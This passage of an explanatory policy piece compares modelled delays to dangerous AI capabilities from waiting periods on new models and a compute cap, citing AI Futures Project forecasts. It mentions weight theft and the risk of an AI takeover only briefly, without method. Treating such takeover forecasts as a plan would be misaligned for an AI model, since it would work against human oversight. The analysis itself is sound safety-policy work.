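Anthropic could still benefit from the six weeks by using them to make its weights much harder to steal. A thief who took the weights could skip the expensive training, and an estimate of delayed capabilities doesn't include the value of preventing that.

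Waiting periods do better in the model because they apply to every new generation:

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones |
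| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

These medians all come from the AI Futures Project, which has long favoured a slowdown, and Lifland stresses that the medians for the longer wait are highly uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Because it uses the same model, its agreement with the group's figures is weak evidence that the model is right.

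Their result also explains why the model gives a shorter delay than Häggström's sum. Six 14-day waits delay research by 84 days only if research stops during each one. In the model, research continues with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse, so the lab loses less than half that time. The waits would slow research more if each new system were a much bigger improvement on the last, because researchers would then lose more by using the old one.

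Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the model, neither waiting period adds close to a year. The 15% cap adds a year, but Larsen and Dean think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place.
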